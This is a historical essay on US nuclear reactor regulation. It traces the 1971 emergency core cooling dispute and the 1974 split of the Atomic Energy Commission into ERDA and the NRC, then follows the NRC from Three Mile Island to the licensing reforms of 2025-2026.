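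Experiments at Oak Ridge added to the uncertainty. Manufacturers maintained that cladding would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. The Oak Ridge scientists found that the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. They also found that cladding tubes might swell to more than double their size, while industry tests had put the limit at 60 percent growth. Swollen tubes could block the channels that emergency water had to flow through.

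### The spring of 1971

Price gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the ACRS. He asked for a paper within a month and wanted no public discussion of the tests until he had it. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs that fiscal year without more money. The researchers had also taken the test model apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it back together. Hanauer asked one of Shaw's officials where else they were in trouble without knowing it.

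The results came at a bad time for the AEC's efforts to promote nuclear power. The Joint Committee was criticising it for slow licensing, and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. At a cabinet meeting on 13 April, Seaborg told Nixon that the chance of a reactor accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". The AEC had a duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, but did not tell it about the tests until two members heard of the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on 26 May. Nine days later, Nixon endorsed the breeder in a message on energy.

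Seaborg called the Office of Management and Budget, formerly the Bureau of the Budget, and asked for emergency money for light-water safety research. The office reluctantly offered $2 million. A senior AEC manager told the Joint Committee that the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

### Rules before the evidence

The AEC had told manufacturers in February 1971 that every reactor must have "abundant emergency core cooling", without saying how much was abundant. On 19 June it announced interim criteria with numerical limits. A company had to calculate what would happen in a loss-of-coolant accident and show that the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam, and that the core would cool before the cladding turned brittle. Because of the Idaho tests, the company also had to assume that all the emergency water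 injected during the blowdown, between a quarter and a third of the supply, would be lost.

Under the criteria, some utilities would have to reduce their reactors' peak output, because a reactor run at lower power has less heat to remove in an accident. The estimated reductions were 7 or 8 percent at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point's second reactor. Shaw thought the rules were too strict. The ACRS generally approved of them but urged the AEC to make clear that they were only an interim solution.

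But Hanauer's task force had not finished its work, and some of its members thought the computer programs companies would use for these calculations were unproven. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. The Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing on 22 June, and the AEC wanted a position by then. It also wanted to reassure the licensing boards.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, published its own study in July. The group argued that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in an accident and might allow a peacetime catastrophe, and it called for a halt to new operating licences. The study contained no new experiments, but it explained the problem in terms journalists could use, and television news covered it. In October the group attacked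 the criteria themselves, saying that 2,300 degrees was too high and the computer programs were highly inadequate.

Some of the AEC's own experts expressed similar doubts more quietly. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the agency that his staff doubted the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Licensing boards were among the main audiences for the criteria, but in December the board for Indian Point's second reactor was not persuaded by them and announced that it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence.

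### The hearings

The AEC had by then decided to hold one hearing on emergency cooling for all reactors, so that the same argument would not delay each plant in turn. The hearing opened on 27 January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The safety part alone, which ended in December 1972, filled 122 volumes and more than 22,000 pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Nader v. Ray* (1973).

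The hearings had eleven full participants, including the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and three states. About sixty citizens' groups took part as one body, with the UCS as their technical advisers. All three members of the hearing board were AEC employees. Even so, in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, their account of the hearings for the UCS, Ford and Kendall (1974) regarded them as a watershed because the AEC had never before let the public investigate how it made its safety policy.

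In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to Schlesinger, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards maintained that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports. This would spare its members the sort of questioning that four of them had faced in the Detroit case, but it would also keep any disagreement among them out of the record.

The two sides later disagreed about what the AEC's own experts thought. In May 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued to close twenty reactors. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), they argued that both the ACRS and the people running the AEC's research on emergency cooling considered the interim criteria inadequate. The commissioners replied that only a few experts had reservations, and that none of those the plaintiffs cited wanted the reactors shut down. These claims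 are partly compatible, since an expert could think the criteria too weak without wanting to close every plant that met them.

The courts left the scientific dispute undecided. The district court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs should have gone to the AEC first. They then went to the AEC, which turned them down, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The court noted that if critical testimony were enough to close reactors, the AEC could hardly hold a hearing on stricter rules without shutting down the industry. It also declined to re-examine the criteria at the request of people who had not taken part in the hearings.

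The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973. It kept three of the four interim criteria with changes in wording, and lowered the limit on cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees. Walker describes the revisions as small but important. The UCS had wanted much more, but the AEC accepted part of its argument about the temperature.

### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first test with a nuclear core on 9 December 1978, seven years later than Phillips had planned and almost four years after the AEC closed. The reactor produced up to 50 thermal megawatts, a sixtieth of the output of a 3,000-megawatt plant. The operators simulated a complete break in one of the main pipes carrying water to the core. Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, reported that water cooled the whole core again within about eight seconds, before the emergency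 system started. Part of the water left in the piping had surged back through the core on its way out. The cladding temperature peaked at about 960 degrees Fahrenheit. In a second test at higher power in May 1979, it peaked at about 1,185 degrees.

The result was reassuring, but the standard computer models had failed to predict the early cooling. The researchers adjusted one model until it reproduced the first test, but it still failed to predict the early cooling in the second. As in 1970, the experiment surprised the people who had modelled it, though this time the cooling worked better than they had predicted.

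In June 1982 the researchers ran a harsher test, changing how the pumps slowed down to prevent the early surge. The emergency system had to cool the core without it, and Adams gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,479 degrees, still far below the legal limit. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) reviewed all the large-break tests in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* and found that only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break. Even when the researchers deliberately weakened the emergency system, it cooled the core.

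LOFT was a scale model, and the instruments attached to its cladding lowered some of the peak temperatures. But it had a real nuclear core and was built to imitate a four-loop plant, so it is much better evidence than the nine-inch core. The original fear, that emergency water would mostly miss the core, was almost certainly wrong for the type of reactor LOFT represented.

The long argument over a break in the largest pipe may have drawn attention away from smaller leaks. The LOFT team turned to small leaks sooner than planned after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Leach and Linebarger found that their models needed more work to predict small leaks as accurately as large ones.

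### A doubt handled badly, or a danger suppressed

Walker thinks the AEC faced a real but solvable technical problem and turned it into a public relations disaster by trying to reassure people before it had worked out the answer. The UCS thought the AEC had put a whole industry into operation before establishing that a vital safety system worked, and had then played down the danger.

The LOFT results support the AEC's view of the danger, and there is little sign that officials concealed a hazard they believed in. The regulatory staff took the Idaho tests seriously but did not think the designs were fundamentally flawed, and Seaborg was less worried than they were. The AEC held back the test results for about three months, then imposed rules that reduced some utilities' power output.

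The UCS was right, however, that the AEC lacked the evidence to be so confident in 1971. The agency turned out to be correct, but it had put off checking, partly because it preferred to spend the money on the breeder. The conflict of missions was less obvious here than in the vote on the Detroit reactor, because the developers' priorities had already helped determine which experiments the regulators could consult.

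A separate regulator would not have had to fund safety research and a breeder reactor from the same budget, as Shaw's division did until it lost responsibility for safety research in 1973. It would still have had to argue with the Bureau of the Budget, and it might have been just as slow to publish bad news.

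## Why Congress split the Commission in 1974, and who received what

Congress created a separate nuclear regulator in October 1974, when it passed the Energy Reorganization Act. The usual explanation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives in a summary of its first fifty years, is that the AEC's missions conflicted.

The plans that led to the 1974 act began because President Nixon wanted to reorganise the government's scattered work on energy, and an oil shortage then made him want to do it quickly. The criticism of the AEC was real, but it doesn't explain the timing, since people had been making it since the Detroit dispute of 1956, and each time the AEC had kept both jobs and rearranged its staff.

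### Three plans in three years

Nixon's first plan, proposed in January 1971, would have merged seven federal departments into four, an idea from an advisory council under Roy Ash. One of the four, a Department of Natural Resources, would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research. The AEC would have kept its other functions, including reactor licensing. The Senate Committee on Government Operations held hearings that summer but never sent the bill to the full Senate.

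This plan came before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and before the public learned of the emergency cooling tests, so officials faced less pressure over regulation than they would two years later. Even so, the conflict of missions is unlikely to have started the reorganisation, since the first version would have left it in place.

Nixon proposed the separation on 29 June 1973, as part of a second plan that would create three agencies. A Department of Energy and Natural Resources would resemble the one he had proposed in 1971. ERDA, the research agency, would combine the AEC's laboratories and production work with most of the government's research on other kinds of energy. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would do the licensing. Nixon also announced a five-year, $10 billion programme of energy research.

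The Senate committee later gave three reasons why the 1973 plan differed so much from the 1971 one: energy research had come to seem more important, the administration had decided to give it a central role, and officials wanted to make the best use of the AEC's existing facilities. The committee did not list the conflict of missions as a reason. On this account, Congress broke up the AEC largely because its laboratories were good enough to form the core of an agency for all kinds of energy. The reactor regulators had no obvious place in that agency, so somebody had to decide what to do with them.

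In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency, ERDA, separately from his other reorganisation plans, because the proposed natural resources department was controversial and would delay the agency. He argued that the country needed "unified direction" to become self-sufficient in energy. In the passage that the committee quoted, he named only ERDA, although the same bill also included the separate regulator.

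The oil embargo therefore hurried the separation along but did not cause it, since Nixon had proposed the new regulator four months earlier.

### Holifield's bill and Ribicoff's

In the House, Chet Holifield sponsored the administration's bill. He had been one of the AEC's closest allies in Congress and now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, which handled reorganisations. He may have found the bill easier to accept because it kept the laboratories, the weapons work and the breeder programme together. The House passed it by 355 votes to 25 on 19 December 1973, six weeks after Nixon's address.

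The Senate took much longer. A subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut held seven days of hearings between December 1973 and March 1974. The administration's witnesses included Ash, who by then ran the Office of Management and Budget, and Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chair. They all wanted Congress to act on the two agencies without waiting for the natural resources department. Ray supported a bill that would take most of her agency's staff and budget away from its commissioners.

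Industry put up little resistance. The witnesses included executives from Westinghouse's power business and a gas company, the head of the coal industry's association and representatives of rural electricity cooperatives. The committee described witnesses from outside the administration as generally favourable. When the Joint Committee asked industry leaders and law professors about a separate regulator in 1961, few wanted one.

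The AEC's critics also mostly supported the bill, but environmental and citizens' groups told the committee that ERDA might favour nuclear power over other kinds of energy and that the new regulator might be too weak. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified, as did representatives of Friends of the Earth and Environmental Action. The committee called Ray and her colleagues back on 13 March to respond.

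The critics had a point about ERDA, since about 90 percent of its proposed budget and 84 percent of its permanent staff would come from the AEC. Separating regulation from promotion would not help solar power if the people running the solar programme had spent their careers on reactors.

The committee tried to deal with this in the bill by declaring that no technology should get "unwarranted priority" and requiring ERDA's two top officials to be energy generalists, which ruled out anyone whose background was mainly in nuclear power. Each of the five assistant administrators for civilian work would get at least 7 percent of civilian programme funds until Congress passed a separate policy on non-nuclear research.

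Ribicoff's committee made even larger changes to the regulator. The administration's bill would only have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission after its other work was transferred. The same commissioners would have stayed without a new Senate vote, and a single Director of Regulation would still have supervised all the regulatory staff. The regulator would have depended on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research.

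The committee thought this would preserve too much of the old system, so it replaced the Director of Regulation with three directors of equal rank, one each for reactor safety, the security of nuclear materials and safety research. All three could go directly to the commissioners. The research director would have a staff, which the committee considered "essential" to a complete separation. The committee also required the regulator to answer reasonable requests for safety studies from citizens' groups taking part in licensing cases.

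The committee wanted the Senate to confirm every member of the new commission, including anyone who moved from the AEC. Its advisers warned that if the AEC were only renamed, requiring sitting commissioners to be confirmed again would amount to Congress removing executive branch officials, which might be unconstitutional. They recommended abolishing the agency to avoid the question. The conflict of missions was one reason for dividing the AEC's work, but the immediate reason for legally abolishing the agency was this technicality about appointments.

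### What survived in the final act

The committee approved its version by ten votes to none on 29 May 1974, and the Senate passed it in August. Members of both chambers then negotiated a final text. The House accepted it on 9 October by 372 votes to 1, the Senate agreed the next day, and President Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, signed it on 11 October.

The Senate won on the main points. The final act abolished the AEC, required the Senate to confirm all five members of the new regulator, now called the NRC, and gave it three offices much like the ones Ribicoff's committee had designed. No more than three commissioners could belong to one party, though Congress exempted former AEC commissioners from this rule for the rest of their existing terms.

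The final act also weakened or dropped other Senate provisions. Ribicoff's committee had wanted the commission to include experts in reactor safety, health and environmental science, but the act did not require this. It also dropped the section entitling citizens' groups to safety studies. The Senate version would have made it a crime for officers or employees of nuclear companies to conceal a dangerous defect, while the final act imposed only a civil penalty, and only on directors and responsible officers. The act gave the NRC fifteen days to tell the public about a significant incident at a plant, instead of the five the Senate committee had allowed.

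The two sides compromised on management. The NRC got an Executive Director for Operations, a post similar to the one the Senate committee had abolished. But Congress forbade this official to stop the three office directors from going to the commissioners. Harold Price had no such protection at the AEC in 1959.

The final act dropped the phrase "unwarranted priority" and directed ERDA to develop all energy sources "consistent with warranted priorities". It gave solar power as an example of what might deserve priority. The Senate had also wanted a permanent Council on Energy Policy, because more than sixty agencies had some part in making it. Congress instead created a temporary Energy Resources Council of senior officials.

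### How much the conflict of missions mattered

In its report, the Senate committee said the act's two main purposes were to bring together the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research and to improve the regulation of nuclear power. It described separating regulation from promotion as an additional purpose, a response to growing criticism that the AEC's two roles were in "basic conflict".

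The committee's argument on research was mostly that the government had neglected energy. In fiscal year 1973 the government spent $642 million on energy research, 3.8 percent of its spending on all research and development. In an October 1973 survey by the National Science Foundation, energy ranked eighth of fourteen research categories. The committee hoped ERDA could develop the technology to make the country self-sufficient as early as 1984.

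Officials put the purposes in a similar order when they asked Ford to sign. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of memos on the act, the Office of Management and Budget listed three major purposes. The first was to consolidate energy research, the second was to separate promotion from regulation, which it called "a reform long sought by many groups", and the third was the new energy council. One of the office's lawyers called the planned signing "the ERDA signing ceremony". The AEC was among the agencies that recommended he sign.

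The lopsided votes are weak evidence of members' motives. A member who cared only about oil imports could vote for the same bill as one who cared only about reactor safety, and combining the two aims probably made the bill easier to pass.

Wellock and Boyle describe their 2025 book as the first detailed account of how the act passed. Eric Boyle, the Energy Department's chief historian, told the Department of Energy (2025) that the book highlights "the various factors" behind the AEC's abolition. Starting from several factors seems better than starting from a single cause.

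Of these factors, the demand for energy research best explains why a president took up the reorganisation and why Congress acted when it did. The conflict of missions better explains how Congress divided the agency, and especially why the Senate went further than Nixon had asked. If lawmakers had cared only about energy research, they could have accepted the administration's renamed AEC, with its old commissioners and no research staff. Instead, the Senate committee spent much of its effort strengthening the regulator.

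The arguments against a separate regulator also weakened as the industry grew. David Toll, the Joint Committee's lawyer, had expected in 1957 that this would happen once nuclear power became commercial. By 1974, 43 reactors produced 6 percent of the country's electricity, and the AEC's regulatory staff had grown to 1,400. The agency expected 1,000 reactors by 2000. This forecast turned out to be far too high, but in 1974 it made a small regulatory division inside a development agency look inadequate.

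Without the energy crisis, the separation would probably have come later. Criticism was growing and the AEC was running out of internal changes to offer, but nobody had managed to pass a bill solely to make the separation since Senator Anderson first raised the idea in the 1950s.

### Dividing the work

Congress gave ERDA all of the AEC's functions except where the act provided otherwise. The NRC received the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions". ERDA also took over research from three other bodies.

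| What moved | From | To | Section of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work and naval reactors | AEC | ERDA | 104(c) and (d) |
| Laboratories, reactor development, uranium enrichment and basic research | AEC | ERDA | 104(c) |
| Research on coal, other fossil fuels and underground power lines | Interior Department | ERDA | 104(e) |
| Solar heating and cooling, and geothermal power | National Science Foundation | ERDA | 104(f) |
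| Development of alternative car engines | Environmental Protection Agency | ERDA | 104(g) |
| Licensing and related regulation | AEC | NRC | 201(f) |
| Licensing boards and appeal board | AEC | NRC | 201(g) |
| Staff needed for regulatory safety research | AEC | NRC | 201(g) |
| Licensing of certain ERDA reactors and waste stores | New power | NRC | 202 |

The weapons work went to ERDA, even though Congress had created the agency mainly to find new sources of energy. The president's budget for fiscal year 1975 included $1,542 million for the military development and production that ERDA would inherit, slightly more than the $1,453 million for the AEC's civilian energy programmes. An active military officer still directed the Division of Military Application. The Senate's bill required ERDA's head to study, with the Secretary of Defense, whether the weapons work should move to the Defense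 Department, but the committee expected it to continue largely unchanged in the meantime.

ERDA therefore remained a large agency with both military and civilian work. Congress had removed one function, the regulation of civilian plants, and widened the range of energy sources the agency covered.

ERDA received 6,320 of the AEC's staff, and the NRC received 1,970. ERDA also took over the AEC's laboratories and factories, where contractors employed about 85,000 more people. The White House expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion to spend in fiscal year 1975 and the NRC about $140 million, so the NRC would be checking the work of people who had far more money for experiments.

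### A regulator with its own research office

The research office was meant to reduce that disadvantage. In 1974 the AEC had 54 people managing safety research. They paid outside contractors, who worked mostly in AEC laboratories, to run the experiments. The Senate committee expected nearly all of these managers to move to the new regulator. The final act left it to the Office of Management and Budget to transfer as many people as were needed for "confirmatory assessment", meaning research to check the safety claims made in licensing.

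The laboratories stayed with ERDA. Congress required ERDA to do research for the NRC when asked, at the NRC's expense, and to give NRC staff access to its facilities. The regulators could now choose and pay for their own experiments, which Price's staff had been unable to do in the dispute over emergency cooling. But they would still use the developer's equipment and scientists.

The second office, for materials and safeguards, grew out of a fear of theft. The AEC conceded that 44 pounds of plutonium might be enough for skilled terrorists to make a bomb. The general in charge of its weapons programmes told senators that private companies would eventually hold more plutonium than the government, even counting the plutonium in the government's weapons. An internal AEC study had called the protection of dangerous material in private hands "entirely inadequate".

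One reason the study gave was that safeguards got less attention than reactor safety within the regulatory staff. The two tasks had competed for the attention of the same managers. The Senate committee responded by giving each task its own director. Separating regulation from promotion would not have solved this problem, because neither task was promotional. Any regulator responsible for several hazards could face it.

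### Limits to the separation

The NRC could inspect only some of what ERDA built. Congress gave it authority over ERDA's demonstration breeders and most new demonstration reactors when they supplied a utility's grid or when ERDA ran them to show they were ready for commercial use. Its authority also covered facilities for storing highly radioactive waste from civilian plants, and some long-term stores for ERDA's own waste. The committee thought contact with these designs would also help regulators learn about new technology before companies applied to use it.

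ERDA remained responsible for the safety of its weapons plants and research reactors. The Senate committee wanted the assistant administrator for environment and safety to inspect and audit the rest of the agency. But this official reported to the same administrator as the people running the plants, much as Price had reported to the AEC's commissioners.

Congress also gave the NRC a task that was not purely regulatory. Within a year, the agency had to survey the country for "nuclear energy center sites", large sites where utilities could build several reactors alongside fuel plants and waste stores. It had to consider the environmental effects and whether the idea was practical, but Congress authorised it to adopt policies encouraging companies to use such sites. This encouragement was much milder than the AEC's subsidies, but the task made the new agency responsible for considering where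 the industry should expand.

The act changed who applied the rules more than it changed the rules themselves. The NRC's licensing powers came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the AEC's lawyers told the Senate committee that those powers would be the same whether Congress abolished the AEC or renamed it. Existing permits, licences and regulations stayed in force, and pending cases continued. A company seeking a reactor licence in February 1975 therefore had to meet much the same requirements as a few months earlier.

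The NRC also inherited some of the AEC's people. Its first five commissioners took office on 23 January 1975, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Their chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The overlap gave the NRC some experience at the start, but it also meant the public would have to judge the agency's independence by its decisions.

### ERDA's short life

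Congress expected parts of the 1974 arrangement to change. It told Ford to recommend by 30 June 1975 whether to create a Department of Energy and Natural Resources, and whether to combine some or all of the government's energy regulators. The Energy Resources Council would close when such a department began or after two years, whichever came first.

ERDA lasted less than three years. On 1 October 1977 it merged with two other agencies to form the Department of Energy. In their history of the department, Fehner and Holl count about twenty organisations with different histories and traditions that went into it, from a dozen departments and agencies. The department took in much of the energy work that Nixon had wanted to coordinate in 1971, but not the Interior Department's responsibility for public lands.

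The weapons programme moved again with the laboratories, so the Department of Energy became responsible for designing, building and testing nuclear weapons. Boyle told the department that more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years had gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including looking after the stockpile and cleaning up old sites.

The NRC stayed outside the new department. Both agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, according to Wellock and Boyle's history.

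## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after the split

The NRC began work with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licensing procedure. Four of its first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to the American Nuclear Society, and the fifth, Richard Kennedy, had spent thirty years in the army.

The commissioners' responsibilities had changed much more, because they no longer had a reactor programme to promote. If the AEC's faults as a regulator came mainly from its conflicting missions, the NRC should have done noticeably better. Critics have since accused it both of being too easy on the nuclear industry and of being so strict that it stopped the industry growing.

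### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut it back because the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, made them think the system had too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the dangerous radioactivity.

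President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published that October, harshly criticized the NRC. It found that the agency's five commissioners had isolated themselves from its management and that the main offices exchanged little information. One commissioner had told Congress that the commissioners were too little involved in setting safety policy. NRC staff at several levels had already warned that relying on the pressurizer level could confuse operators, but the issue "fell between the cracks". Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made this mistake in September 1977, though they recovered in time.

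Any large agency could have these faults, whatever its missions. Congress may have contributed to them in 1974, when it gave three office directors direct access to the commissioners. That protected the directors from a manager who might suppress a warning, but did little to make them talk to one another.

Kemeny and his colleagues also thought some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. By then the NRC had been free of promotional duties for more than four years. Changing an agency's legal duties evidently does not quickly change its employees' habits, especially when most employees keep the same jobs.

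The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. Although the commission was worried about safety, it thought the regulator needed a clearer chain of command more than it needed protection from the president. In 1980, Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more control over the staff.

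Complaints of leniency continued. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change at the plants. The title came from an NRC official's complaint in 1987. The count is hard to interpret because a regulator also closes an issue without a new requirement when it studies the issue and finds it unimportant. But if POGO's complaint was right, the industry had captured the NRC, and removing the duty to promote nuclear power would not have prevented that.

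### A regulator that does not pay for delay

The opposite complaint is that an agency responsible only for safety has an incentive to be too cautious. The NRC would be blamed if a reactor it licensed melted down, but not if a utility abandoned a reactor and burned coal instead, even though the smoke may kill people too. Its officials therefore have good reason to ask for another study. AEC commissioners had at least some reason to consider what would replace a reactor they refused.

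President Trump made this argument in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. He complained that the NRC had tried to shield Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the harm its caution did. He also objected that it charged applicants by the hour, which he thought rewarded slow reviews. This second objection is weaker than the first, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and the fees mostly repay it, so a longer review costs the applicant more without giving the agency more to spend.

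The NRC has always given some weight to costs. Since the 1980s it has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant is worth its cost, unless the change is needed to protect the public adequately. Even so, the incentive is real, though the timing makes it doubtful that this incentive stopped the building of reactors.

Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and fewer than thirty in 1974. They ordered only four in 1975 and nine more by the end of 1978, then none for almost thirty years. They eventually cancelled all thirteen of the orders from 1975 to 1978. Utilities were already postponing and cancelling plants in 1974, while the AEC was still in charge, so the NRC's arrival probably did not cause the collapse, even though the two seem to coincide. Moving the same people and rules to another agency also seems unlikely to have cut orders so quickly. The accident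 at Three Mile Island came after the last of these orders, so it cannot explain the collapse, although it helps explain why orders did not recover.

Slower growth in demand for electricity is a better explanation. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, so utilities needed twice as many power stations every ten years. In 1974, after the oil embargo, demand stopped growing, and growth never returned to its old pace. Utilities also cancelled coal-fired plants, which the NRC did not regulate.

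Construction costs support critics of safety rules more than critics of the split. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs, excluding interest. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per unit of capacity rose by about 23 percent a year. For reactors still under construction at the time of the accident, it rose by about 5 to 10 percent a year. Costs therefore rose fastest for plants started under the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

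Regulation may still have caused much of this increase, because the AEC was adding requirements in the early 1970s, including the emergency cooling rules and the environmental reviews after *Calvert Cliffs*. But manufacturers were also selling plants far larger than any they had run, and had to correct designs during construction. A critic can reasonably blame tighter safety rules for some of the cost without blaming Congress for moving the regulators to a new agency.

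Licensing times also began to lengthen before 1975, and the average construction permit review had nearly doubled by 1970. Construction then slowed too. Plants that opened around 1970 had typically taken five or six years to build, while many that opened in the 1980s had taken ten or more. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for a time and ordered changes to equipment, control rooms and operator training. Some of these changes applied to half-built plants, where replacing finished work was expensive.

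High interest rates made these delays much more costly. If a company borrows evenly over six years at 6 percent, interest adds about 20 percent to the construction cost by the time the plant opens. Doubling either the construction time or the interest rate raises that to about 45 percent, and doubling both raises it to more than 110 percent. American banks' main lending rate passed 20 percent in 1980. Dividing the final bill between regulation and interest makes little sense, because longer delays added more interest and higher rates made each delay more expensive.

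Some companies did much better than others under the same regulator. Florida Power & Light began building its second reactor at St. Lucie in 1977 and had it running in 1983, although the NRC was rewriting its requirements for most of that time. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never sold electricity commercially. Local opposition and management both account for part of the difference.

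The few recent projects don't settle the argument. The NRC reviewed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia from 2008 to 2012 before licensing them. Finishing both then took more than eleven years and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because construction started before the design was complete. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million on getting one approved, a serious obstacle for a young company. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but that November NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first project because the electricity would have cost too much.

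In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the Trump administration's changes as an experiment to test whether overregulation had really held nuclear power back. It is a poor experiment because large technology companies also began looking for electricity to run AI, and Congress approved $3 billion for demonstrations of advanced reactors. If construction recovers, those who blamed overregulation and those who didn't will both be able to claim they were right.

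### A regulator told to enable

Congress had begun to answer the complaint about delay before Trump returned to office. In 2019 it told the NRC to measure its performance and prepare a licensing process suited to many kinds of advanced reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both chambers passed by large majorities, went further and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to commit it to regulating efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. The version the commissioners adopted in January 2025 still begins with protecting the public, but describes the agency as doing so by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

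Congress now requires the NRC's commissioners to consider what is lost when they refuse or delay a reactor. This duty is weaker than the AEC's, because the NRC does not have to find customers for reactors, but it restores a little of the balancing that defenders of a single commission wanted in the 1950s.

How much this changes depends largely on who runs the agency. Ho Nieh, who became its chairman in January 2026, told the American Nuclear Society's annual conference that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". He said that enabling deployment meant matching the rules to the real risks and was "not a shortcut". His message was warmer than the one James Schlesinger gave the industry in 1971.

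Trump's order of May 2025 was more drastic. He told the NRC to revise all its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen. He also gave it at most eighteen months to decide on new reactors and one year to decide on keeping existing ones running. An earlier order, from February 2025, had already required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) called this a radical departure for one of the government's most independent agencies.

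Under the new procedure, the NRC and the White House must agree on a draft rule before the public sees it. If they cannot agree, the president decides. Camacho found that the review had sometimes slowed rulemaking. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

On 13 June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January. ProPublica (2026) reported that Hanson was the first NRC commissioner to be fired, and that the firing came after he had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. Annie Caputo, a Republican who wanted to relax some safety standards, resigned that summer. That left three commissioners, the minimum the NRC legally needs to act, until new appointments filled the other seats in December.

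Staff were leaving as well. From late January 2025 to mid-February 2026, ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that more than 500 of about 2,800 staff had left during 2025. Those who left included the general counsel, the executive director for operations and many senior technical experts.

The NRC nevertheless became faster. In *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse* (Whitehouse, 2026), Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, credited it with issuing its first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade, to the Bill Gates-backed company TerraPower, months ahead of schedule. The NRC also renewed the licence of the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under a year, its fastest renewal. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, more than a year before Trump's order. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a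 think tank that wants more reactors, told Camacho that the agency had already been getting faster and that the White House hadn't realised this at first.

### The new rules in late 2026

In March 2026, 21 months before its legal deadline, the NRC finalised Part 53, the licensing process for advanced reactors that Congress had requested in 2019. In July it proposed a 553-page revision of its main licensing rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) suggests that this revision might be the most consequential in a generation. Trump's order set a deadline of 23 November for final rules, and the agency finalised several in the weeks before it.

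One of these rules changes the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. The NRC used to wait until its staff had finished their technical review before holding a hearing, and hearings often took years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a hearing will now start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts a disputed issue. Most should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The safety standards stay the same, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the finished review.

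Another rule narrows the work of the ACRS. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported on 12 November that the committee will concentrate on the issues that matter most for safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. This seems a sensible use of part-time experts when a company wants to build another copy of a familiar plant. But someone must decide in advance what is novel or important, and an accident can begin with something as ordinary as a loose part, as it did at the Detroit reactor in 1966.

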